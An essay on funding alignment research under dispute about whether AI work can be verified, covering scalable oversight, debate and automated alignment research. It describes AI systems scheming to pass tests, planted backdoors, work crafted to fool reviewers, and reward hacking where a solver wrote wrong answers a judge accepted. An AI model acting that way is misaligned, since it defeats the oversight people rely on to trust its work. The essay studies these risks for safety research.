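# Funding alignment research when it is disputed whether AI work can be checked

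## What it means to say that checking is easier than doing

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, even as the systems become more capable. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, also gives the opinion that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Both claims can be true if today's methods depend on something that may stop being enough, possibly human judgement. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) expected this method to start failing once tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

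Every piece of work has a producer, who writes the program or drafts the safety plan, and a judge, who decides whether to accept it. Either may be a person or an AI system, although a person ultimately has to decide what to trust. The verification premise is the claim that judging a piece of work stays easier than producing it, even when AI systems produce work beyond human ability. Most of the dispute is about that last condition. Few people doubt that a reader can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write either, but it is much less obvious that a person can do the same with a code base or a safety argument that no human could have written.

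Leike, who worked at OpenAI when he gave his talk, used computer code as his example. Suppose a language model writes an entire code base. A human reviewer will miss subtle bugs in it, because people are not good at finding bugs even in human code. Now suppose a second model reads the code and reports that a certain line, given a certain input, does something the programmer didn't intend. The reviewer can check that line to see whether the report is true. Confirming the bug takes far less effort than finding it, so a person with an AI assistant can judge code they could neither write nor review alone. Leike acknowledged that this works only if the assistant finds the bugs. A reviewer who confirms every reported bug can still approve a program that contains an unreported one.

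How far the example generalises matters to funders, because whether people can hand safety work to AI depends on checking being easier than doing. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike proposed that AI systems should do most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it. He told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the aim was to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks, which might multiply research output by ten, a hundred or a thousand, and that one could then add researchers by buying more chips. No grant programme for human scientists offers comparable returns. But the extra output is useful only if somebody can tell which results are sound. Otherwise, the money buys a large volume of work in which sound research can't be distinguished from convincing imitations.

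Leike also argued that if alignment research is no easier to judge than to produce, purely human research is in trouble too, because a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it was one. A foundation that pays specialists already relies on some version of the premise that judging research is easier than producing it. This shows how much depends on the premise, but not that it is true, least of all when the producer is much more capable than the judge.

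### The analogy with P and NP

The standard theoretical support comes from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, where "quickly" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a supplied proof of a "yes" answer. For example, Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a sudoku puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a completed grid is trivial. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but that no method can find quickly.

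Lecture slides from Stanford define a checker, or verifier, for a set L as a program V that always finishes and for which an item w belongs to L if and only if V accepts the pair (w, c) for some certificate c. For NP, the certificate must also be short and V must be fast. In Sudoku, w is the puzzle and c is the filled-in grid. Acceptance proves that w belongs to L, but rejection can mean either that w does not belong or that the producer supplied the wrong certificate, and the judge cannot tell which.

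A day after Leike's essay reached the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted an objection there, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He pointed out that NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the claim that checking is easier than solving within NP is weak evidence about problems in general.

One commenter thought this unfair to the theory. For any yes-or-no problem, a judge can ignore the submitted proof and solve the problem afresh, so checking by the best available method never takes more computation than solving. The interesting claim is that for some problems it takes far less. That is correct, but the analogy is of limited help because P and NP compare two tasks for the same machine, while the verification premise compares tasks for two parties of unequal ability. A human checking superhuman work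 can't fall back on redoing it.

### A program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample was the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no general method can decide whether any given program halts. Computer Things' *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023) explains that any proposed halt-detector will give the wrong answer for some program and input. To prove this, take any detector and write a program that runs the detector on the program itself, then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The program loops for ever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever", so the detector is wrong about it.

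A commenter on the post accepted the mathematics but denied that it matters much for delegation. Suppose a judge asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. The judge can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a finer ruler. A judge who asks for a program that halts, and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can also send it back. On this view, the impossibility matters only if the judge must rule correctly on everything submitted, whereas someone who delegates work can reject whatever is unclear and ask for something easier to check.

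Another commenter said the producer should supply a proof along with the program, and should expect to get both back if the proof is too hard to follow. To show that a program halts, the proof could be the number of steps it takes, and the judge would then run it for that long. A proof can make checking much easier, as in another example from the thread, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. A producer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but a judge who sees only the product has to factor it, which is very hard for large numbers. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the judge only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime.

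Engineers already limit some inputs to forms they can check. Since it is difficult to be sure that a piece of HTML is harmless, many websites let users write only in a simpler format such as Markdown, which gives users less freedom but is easier to check. A judge of research who followed the same rule would reject some good work because its producer could not make its merit plain. If the most important alignment ideas are hard to demonstrate in this way, a strict judge will avoid accepting bad work but will also accept very little of value.

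The rule also has a weakness, because it works only if the judge can tell what is clear from what only seems clear. A defender of the counterexample argued in the thread that an adversary looks for precisely the work that will fool the judge, so asking for another try doesn't protect against a submission that looks fine. The commenter who gave the sand-pile reply expected that somebody could then point out the trick and that the judge would recognise it, and asked for counterexamples. The defender answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The sand-pile commenter then cited the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries this commenter had looked at, laypeople could fairly easily recognise the flaw once someone pointed to it.

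In software, tests can resolve this last disagreement. Someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can settle the question by attacking the system, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. Researchers can also search for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm and see how common they are. But there is no comparable way to demonstrate that a plan for controlling a system more capable than its makers would work, except by carrying it out.

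One example is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none requires ruling out bugs in every line and for every input. An AI assistant may repeatedly report problems for people to fix without ever giving them a good reason to think that none remain. One participant compared the question of whether a plan is free of any hidden dangerous message to co-NP, the class of problems in which "no" answers have short proofs. A flaw is a short proof that the plan is bad, but there may be no short proof that it is good. Claims of safety tend to be claims that no flaw exists, so they may have no short proof either.

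### Easier, and easy enough

The premise is usually phrased as a comparison, which can be true even when checking is hard. Wentworth drew this distinction in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he tried to locate his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano has sometimes said that verification is easier than generation, but Wentworth guessed that Christiano believes the stronger claim that verification is generally easy. Delegation is viable for all kinds of work only if the stronger claim is true.

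Leike's own evidence from academic peer review shows that checking can be much easier than doing without being fully reliable. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers who spend three hours each use 12, less than one-eightieth of the time. Leike reports that separate committees made the same accept-or-reject decision 77 per cent of the time, and agreed on accepting the highest-rated papers 94 per cent of the time. He finds this impressive for so little effort. The 77 per cent figure is less impressive given that two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, assuming each accepted a quarter of submissions. Agreement also doesn't establish that a decision is right, since two committees can share a blind spot. In his 2022 essay, Leike claims only that the principle holds for the task of writing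 a paper that gets into the conference.

His example of nutritional supplements is in some ways more telling. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, but they would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in a supplement. They therefore can't reliably judge quality, and low-quality products flood the market. Testing a pill may well be easier than manufacturing it, but a buyer without a laboratory still can't test it.

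How reliable a judge has to be depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In the thread on halting, the defender of the counterexample said that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if a missed error meant a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching bad work. This seems right for fraud, because an accountant who catches one false invoice in three makes repeated fraud too risky to be worthwhile. It may be quite wrong for a safety plan. If a company deploys a powerful system on the strength of one flawed argument, a good average record of catching flaws will not undo the harm. Leike accepted part of this when he wrote that automated alignment research needs closer scrutiny than other AI work, because it would shape the next generation of systems and so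 could give AI a way to gain power over people.

Selection makes the judge's task harder still. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier statement of the same plan, objected that optimising for strategies which look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies which fool the reviewer. A little arithmetic shows the effect. Let g be the share of submitted work that is sound, a the probability that the judge accepts sound work, and b the probability that the judge accepts flawed work. The share of accepted work that is sound is then

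ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

If, for illustration, half of the work is sound, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of sound work and 10 per cent of flawed work, then 90 per cent of the accepted work is sound. If producers get better at making flawed work look right, so that the judge accepts half of it and nothing else changes, that share falls to 64 per cent. Judging and producing the work each take as much effort as before, but more than a third of the accepted work is now flawed.

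Leike conceded that adversarial work may be much harder to judge than honest work. He gave an example from alignment research: someone who controls only the randomness in a training run can plant a hidden backdoor in the model, and an evaluator who does not know this is possible will find nothing wrong in the code. He also left open how much of checking's advantage over doing remains when the evaluator cannot run the code for fear of what it might do. He thought it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to check it.

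So the funder's question is whether judges can catch enough of the flaws that matter, at a price somebody will pay, when the producer may be trying to get past them. The answer need not be the same for all of alignment research. The speaker in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* stresses that some parts of it seem easier to evaluate than others. The lines of work that compete for money also ask very different things of a judge:

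- Scalable oversight develops methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, for example with AI critics or debates.
- In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope that it generalises beyond the supervisor's errors.
- Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the research that should make later AI systems safe.
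- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, as evidence about how it will behave.
- Work on formal guarantees seeks machine-checkable proofs that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, agency and optimisation are.
- Governance research concerns the laws, standards and agreements under which companies build AI, including measures to slow its development.

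## The main positions and the scenarios a funder should plan for

### A researcher whose work people can still read

By 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic and had grown more hopeful. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, still says that nobody knows how to align superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). But he argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, and the model can then solve the harder problem for them. He thinks people could supervise such a model because human experts can read and understand research done at a human level. He adds that if humans could ever have worked out how to align superintelligence, a model with the same ability could too.

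The plan depends on the human-level researcher being at work before models act in ways nobody understands. Developers now read a model's outputs when they make training data, go through records of its behaviour and measure their own progress, which is why Leike says today's alignment work is "on easy mode". Once they can't understand how models act, they would be raising the score on a test they could neither inspect nor fully trust.

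It also has to do fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, which lack the clear, agreed criteria for success that experts have for crisp tasks such as proving a theorem. Leike reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight was aimed at them. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason don't improve the results. Leike accepts that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task.

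Leike's answer is to make progress measurable wherever possible. In weak-to-strong training, for example, researchers calculate the "performance gap recovered". Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60 per cent on a task and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 90. If the strong model scores 81 when trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70 per cent of the gap. An AI researcher could try a thousand variants of the method, and anyone could see which scored highest. Researchers measure the alignment of models already in use by having one AI try to lead the model into misbehaving and another score the transcript. Leike calls this automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure available. Where no measure exists, he would write a rubric, let AI researchers optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat.

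However, calculating the gap requires correct answers. Researchers have them for their test tasks, because they chose tasks they could mark, but not for the work the method is meant for. A rising score shows that a method works on the test tasks, but somebody still has to judge whether it will work elsewhere. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected more broadly to Sam Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). He wrote that great science comes from new models of the world that no number can compare with the old ones. If alignment still needs an advance of that kind, AI researchers could improve every metric without finding it.

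For the parts of research that depend on taste, Leike suggests that developers could make training data specifically for taste, or let models try many things, including dull ones, then filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting results many times. Even if this fails, he argues, automating the engineering would make human researchers far more productive, because decisions about taste take up very little of their time. That may be true, but a decision that takes an hour can determine whether the next month's work is useful. A reader of the post also doubted that anyone can separate taste from the rest, because a model that writes a code base decides what to plot and which patterns to flag, and nobody has time to check every such choice.

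A funder who agrees with Leike would pay for computing power, for engineers who turn models into researchers, and for better metrics. His post cites an informal poll, taken around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which alignment managers (presumably his colleagues) said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That is a lot, but it is evidence of AI's value as an assistant to people who still make the judgements.

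### Flaws that the buyer does not know to look for

Wentworth's pessimism about delegating alignment work starts from the flaws people miss in everyday products. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he claims that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find it bad in ways that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. A desk and screen, for example, can hold his neck at an awkward angle that he adjusts to without thinking, and the pain comes hours later with no obvious cause. Likewise, he expects delegated alignment work to have important flaws that nobody sees, because people don't fully understand what they want from it or what to pay attention to.

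A failure may not show which part was flawed either. Wentworth imagines a company in which a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive, one-off product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the worker who built a backup connector can't tell whether the connector caused the failure, and finding out would be a large project of its own.

Some readers thought that the household examples pointed the other way. One noted that a person can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Another pointed out that buyers have far less time than a full investigation would take, and that a purchase can be good despite flaws such an investigation would find. Wentworth agreed that people can easily outsource whatever they can easily check, but he worries that some important properties are not easy to check. In his view, if there is even one property of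 an AI system that people must establish to survive it, and they can't, then they can't safely outsource its alignment. He suggests that such a property might be whether the system is strategically deceptive, or whether its notion of "human" carries over to new situations as ours does.

This argument is much better than the one about furniture, because it doesn't depend on most things being hard to check. Mark Xu, who had worked with Christiano, replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. If a training process keeps producing the detectable kinds, developers learn that the process is dangerous and can stop or change it. But he thought present understanding was too poor to give good odds of finding everything that matters this way. Another participant doubted that companies would stop even if they found clear deception. Detection is worth more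 to a funder who expects companies or governments to act on it.

Xu also said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano. Xu said Christiano doesn't believe that checking is generally easy or that delegation is fundamentally viable, and thinks it is hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, not the claim that checking is easier than doing. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator is evidence against the second claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. The objection seems right about Christiano's view, but delegation still requires checking to be easy enough.

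Shah's own case for delegation hardly uses the comparison. Suppose AI systems twice as capable as people exist, and somebody has to align systems four times as capable. If the existing systems are misaligned, more research by humans alone is unlikely to change much. If they are aligned, using them must improve the odds. So delegating looks no worse than refusing to delegate. The argument assumes that AI progress comes in fairly small steps and that the person deciding can't affect its pace. Shah accepts that the difficulty of checking matters to the decision whether to work on slowing AI down. A foundation that pays for research on regulation is trying to affect the pace, so it can't simply adopt his conclusion.

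Wentworth gives almost no probability to the view he attributes to Christiano. He doesn't expect outsourcing most alignment work to AI to usually work, but he puts a "significantly-nonzero" probability on people doing it successfully. Delegation might succeed even if nobody could have known in advance that it would.

### Between mathematics and pure judgement

Wentworth and Christiano argued about this in 2022, in a discussion of Leike's plan. Wentworth raised the objection about work that fools its reviewers, and Christiano answered that how much this matters depends on the field. He said that in mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise a good result far more easily than they can produce one, even when nobody has stated it formally, whereas in other fields everything depends on complicated judgements. Alignment seemed to him to be somewhere in the middle, with large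 differences between its strands.

Wentworth agreed that fields differ in how easily their work can be checked. He argued that checking is easy where researchers have robust mathematical definitions of what they study, and that alignment lacks such definitions for its key concepts. He sees finding them as the purpose of agent foundations, so his pessimism about checking is also a reason to fund that work. Christiano replied that people can recognise a robust definition more easily than they can come up with one. If so, AI systems could propose definitions too, which would weaken the case for funding human theorists.

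A third participant brought up AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent many years learning which attacks a cipher must withstand, and he guessed that designing AES itself took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. Judging one more cipher may take little effort, but only because the field has already learned how to judge ciphers. Alignment is a much younger field and may still have most of that learning to do.

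Christiano thinks the length of the evaluation matters. When reviewers have little time, he considers it obviously easier to fool them than to do good work. When they have a long time and well-informed critics to point out flaws, he expects good work to become the easier way to pass, depending on the kind of work. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that only a minute fraction of the ten-page proposals that would look good to a given reviewer would actually be good, because being good is a further demanding condition. Christiano pointed out that this applies equally to proposals written by people. The reply was that a person can trust the reasoning behind their own proposal as well as the finished document, and that an AI might find it easier to fake a line of reasoning that people can understand than to actually reason that way.

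Christiano considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing alignment research directly. Direct work still matters because AI systems may turn out to be better at causing trouble than at alignment, and because some work has to happen in sequence, so a large effort later can't replace a smaller one now. People who are good at alignment research are more likely to know what to look for when they train an AI to do it. And if alignment can't be solved, it would help to find out early. A funder who accepts this will keep funding human researchers while also funding efforts to automate their work.

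Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives a more detailed account of the middle ground. It sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether an explanation fits the data, what the explanation predicts, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, and he considers the human record of evaluating such work fairly weak. He wouldn't call the theory of relativity conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual achievement, because people could check it by mathematics and experiment.

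Much alignment research is normal science by this standard. Researchers can run experiments on AI models at computer speed and look inside them, which is better access than neuroscientists have to brains. But threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (the arguments that a particular system is safe) are largely conceptual. Carlsmith thinks more of this conceptual work is needed on the way to safe superintelligence, but he is "cautiously optimistic" that an AI researcher as good as the best humans doesn't require major conceptual advances.

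He then argues that research people can evaluate well can help them with research they can't evaluate well. Experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people find them. Or they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach the same results. In both experiments, somebody knows the answer, but the person being tested can't work it out unaided. If AI systems could run thousands of experiments like these, people might learn which kinds of assistance to trust.

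Output-focused evaluation judges a piece of work itself, while process-focused evaluation judges the system and training that produced it. A manager reviewing code may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not the ones the employee hides on purpose. If she has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any, her review may be enough. With AI, researchers might train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. Interpretability could add evidence about what the model is trying to do.

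The argument from easier to harder evaluation is weakest at its last step. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, where people agree less about what is right. Somebody would have to judge that success with string theory and planted errors carries over to a safety case, and that judgment is itself conceptual. He also assumes for most of the argument that the AI systems aren't scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). A scheming system could behave well in the tests that people use to predict its behaviour.

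Still, Carlsmith gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on alignment researchers. Companies want AI to do biology, engineering and other work that is hard to evaluate, so they will spend heavily on the evaluation problems that alignment research also faces. In a reply to a reader of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he agreed that the market will also want AI to be good at conceptual thinking, since ordinary science requires it. But he warns that this help may come too late. Companies might automate AI development long before they automate biology, and they can usually try again after a mistake in a drug programme, which may not be possible with alignment. His view therefore supports funding ways to slow AI development as well as research on evaluation, because even a good automated researcher needs enough time and computing power to finish the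 work.

### Honest researchers and misleading assessments

Shah assumed that aligned AI researchers can only help. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, dispute this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They worry that people and AI systems could work honestly and still produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. They deliberately leave out scheming, as well as the case in which everyone looks for a solution and knows that they haven't found one.

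In one scenario, a series of AI agents help to align their successors. Agent N and its human colleagues study how to align the more capable Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At least two parts of each assessment are fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, not just uncertain. One is deciding what indirect tests reveal, since developers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Another is combining many uncertain results into one probability.

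Scientists often make this kind of mistake and recover from it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. The Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea. The mistake did no great harm in the meantime. But an AI developer who relies on a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

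Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to find than those of human researchers. One is that developers train the AI to win human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 errors that reviewers catch nine times in ten, and 100 that they catch one time in ten. After review, 100 errors remain, and 90 of them are the kind reviewers usually miss. If developers then train the model on the reviewers' decisions, the training strongly discourages the first kind of error but only weakly discourages the second. Similar reviewers checking the work again would find few mistakes and might conclude that the research was excellent. Human authors also learn what gets past reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI research to be stronger.

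AI systems doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who noticed could fix that in seconds. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so information could also leak in ways that a human reviewer would never check.

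Correlated evidence could mislead even if every paper is correct within its limits. Suppose that an AI has written ten papers, each of which reports that its successor isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that all ten may depend on one theory of how AI models behave. As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance beforehand that the successor is scheming, and that each study would wrongly clear a scheming model 30 per cent of the time and always clear an honest one. If the studies were independent, ten reassuring results would reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 680,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten studies would clear any model, the chance of scheming is about one in 81.

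With these figures, an eleventh study based on the same theory would change almost nothing, while an equally fallible study based on something else would reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 270. So a funder should prefer a project that tests a shared assumption to another that relies on it, even if the second is better executed. For the same reason, Leike's suggestion of replicating results many times is less reassuring if copies of the same model do the replicating, because they will catch accidents but may all share the original mistake.

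The correlations can be hard to find. AI researchers may share weights and training data, while their human reviewers share biases. Asking an agent to select the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Agents could also produce more research than anyone can review with care, or rely on arguments that no human can follow. If they start to design their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will carry over into all the research that aims to improve scores on it, which is a particular danger for a programme built on measurable targets.

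None of this shows how often such errors would occur. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research, even after human review. Human researchers also share assumptions and have to decide what indirect tests mean, so going back to human research alone wouldn't remove the problem. Bowkis and colleagues don't want to abandon automation. They want methods that make AI systems reliable on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, either through training on easier tasks whose lessons carry over or through forms of scalable oversight that can handle correlated evidence. They propose tests of both. In the later stages of automation they describe, human researchers would be in much the same position as a funding body that judges the results of its grants.

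### Three scenarios

A funder can't wait for the dispute to be settled, but it can plan for a few possible outcomes.

- In the wide scenario, the verification premise holds for nearly all the work that safety depends on, including matters of judgement.
- In the partial scenario, it holds for work that people can measure, test or formally prove, but not for matters of judgement.
- In the failure scenario, it fails for most of the work that safety depends on.

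The premise concerns people who have help, so the scenarios describe what people could check with good tools and enough time, not what today's reviewers can manage. Even in the wide scenario, somebody has to develop the tools, and funding them may be why people use them in time.

The wide scenario doesn't require every task to be crisp. People find it hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet they judge such pictures reliably. It would be enough if people could also reliably judge threat models and safety cases once a good AI critic had pointed out their flaws. The scenario also doesn't require judges to accept every good proposal. In the 2022 discussion, Leike said that rejecting bad proposals matters far more, because more computing power can always produce more proposals. He thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal without AI assistance.

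The partial scenario is more dangerous than it sounds. If people can check nine-tenths of a safety case and the last tenth is a judgement about what the rest means, an error in that judgement can make the whole case worthless. Wentworth's point about a single uncheckable property applies here as much as in the failure scenario. But the partial scenario does provide much reliable work to base the judgement on and perhaps, if Carlsmith is right, ways to improve the judgement itself.

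None of the authors uses these three labels, so the placements in the table are inferences from what they wrote.

| Author | Nearest scenario | Spending that the position implies |
|---|---|---|
| Leike (2026) | Partial | Measurable targets, and the computing power and engineering to build AI researchers |
| Christiano | Partial, with some strands of alignment close to wide | Human research and the automation of research, in comparable amounts |
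| Carlsmith | Partial, with a chance of moving towards wide | Experimental research that improves the evaluation of conceptual work, and measures that buy time |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Partial, with a risk of failure as AI work outgrows its reviewers | Methods for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, before people hand those tasks over |
| Wentworth | Failure | Human work on agent foundations |

The wide scenario has no row of its own. Leike came closest to it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he wrote that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research, as in many other fields. His 2026 plan requires less, only that people can measure a good part of the work and read what a human-level AI researcher produces. That AI researcher then takes over the harder problem. The wide scenario still deserves some attention, because a funder who rules it out will undervalue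 tools that could make nearly everything checkable.

Most of the disagreement about money is therefore among people who expect something like the partial scenario. Leike starts from the same fact as Bowkis and colleagues, that researchers have made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. Leike concludes that AI researchers should begin with what people can measure, and that this may be enough to get useful automation. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy tasks need money now, because every safety assessment will depend on them. A funder who expects the partial scenario still has to decide whether measurable work can reduce the need for judgement quickly enough.

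The scenarios also leave open how hard alignment itself is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes an easy case in which developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. In that case a funder might see good results even though people never learn to judge difficult conceptual research. Conversely, people might learn to check every proposed solution and find that none works.

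## Scalable oversight, weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research

Three of the lines of work competing for funding use AI systems to help make other AI systems safe. Automated alignment research increases the amount of work to be judged. Weak-to-strong training tries to make that work sound before anyone judges it. Scalable oversight tries to make judges better at telling sound work from flawed work. The three depend to very different degrees on the premise that AI work can be checked.

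### A critic that points to the flaw

AI critique is the simplest form of scalable oversight. An AI system gives an answer to a task, and a second model looks for flaws in it. A person, or a weaker model that people trust, reads the answer and the criticism and gives a verdict. Developers can use the verdict to decide whether to rely on that answer, or collect many verdicts and use them as the reward to train a model.

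The code base example relies on the premise twice. The reviewer must be right about the line the critic points to, and the critic must have raised the flaws that matter.

In his 2023 talk, Leike described a way to measure whether an AI critic helps, even on tasks where people can't check the answers. Researchers take a real answer and plant a flaw in a copy of it. They show each judge either the original or the flawed copy, with or without AI help, and count how often the judge finds the flaw. They need to know only that the copy is worse, not whether the original was correct. When his team tried this with summaries, people who saw a model's critiques found more flaws, though the effect was modest. An audience member objected that a judge might detect traces of the tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out. A critic that finds planted flaws may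 also miss the kinds that nobody thought to plant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and abstract puzzles, where they could check every verdict. In three of the five pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when they heard only the answer's author defend it. The score averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

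In the successful pairings, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful ones, critic and judge were about equally good at classifying answers, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's claims. A critic can therefore replace a judge's own checking as well as add to it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and they don't know whether the result extends to fuzzier work.

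Two details matter for safety. With a critic, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct answers about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit, at least when the researchers were only using the models and not training them.

### Two debaters and a judge

Sometimes the critic's claim is itself hard to check. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets another model answer the critic. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. Training the models to win rewards each one for exposing the other's mistakes. The debaters can also narrow the dispute to the step they disagree on, so the judge doesn't have to rule on the whole claim.

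Theory suggests that debate could save a great deal of human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's burden as the fewest bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very little inspection can be enough even for complex problems. The result concerns yes-or-no questions with exact answers, and the judge still has to be right about the part they read.

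*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a human judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond their ability to reason. A related problem doesn't depend on the judge's ability. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the wrong step. Theorists have designed versions of debate to reduce this problem, but those versions rest on assumptions of their own.

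*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* also points out that most favourable results come from experiments in which researchers hide reference material from the judge. The debaters can then help by quoting the hidden text, which is easier than helping someone follow an argument that is too hard for them. More recent experiments avoid this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a strong model. They chose the questions and participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent with debate, but didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

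That is good evidence that hearing both sides helps people correct mistakes. But after the debates, judges did only slightly better than the 50 per cent they would have scored by guessing. Carro and colleagues got 65 per cent by taking a weighted vote of several people. They also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 51 to 58 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Weaker AI judges gave mixed results, and some did worse after a debate, so a developer who wants to replace human judges with cheap models can't assume that the human results will transfer.

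Debate may be more useful for training models than for settling single questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both solver and critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy. Preventing this drop in accuracy matters most when nobody has the correct answers, because developers then can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

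Without a limit on length, however, the critic swayed the judge by writing a lot and won almost every exchange. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words. They think models will probably learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless developers restrict the players, but they concede that a cap can stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. A mathematical error can often be explained in 150 words, but an objection to a safety case may need more.

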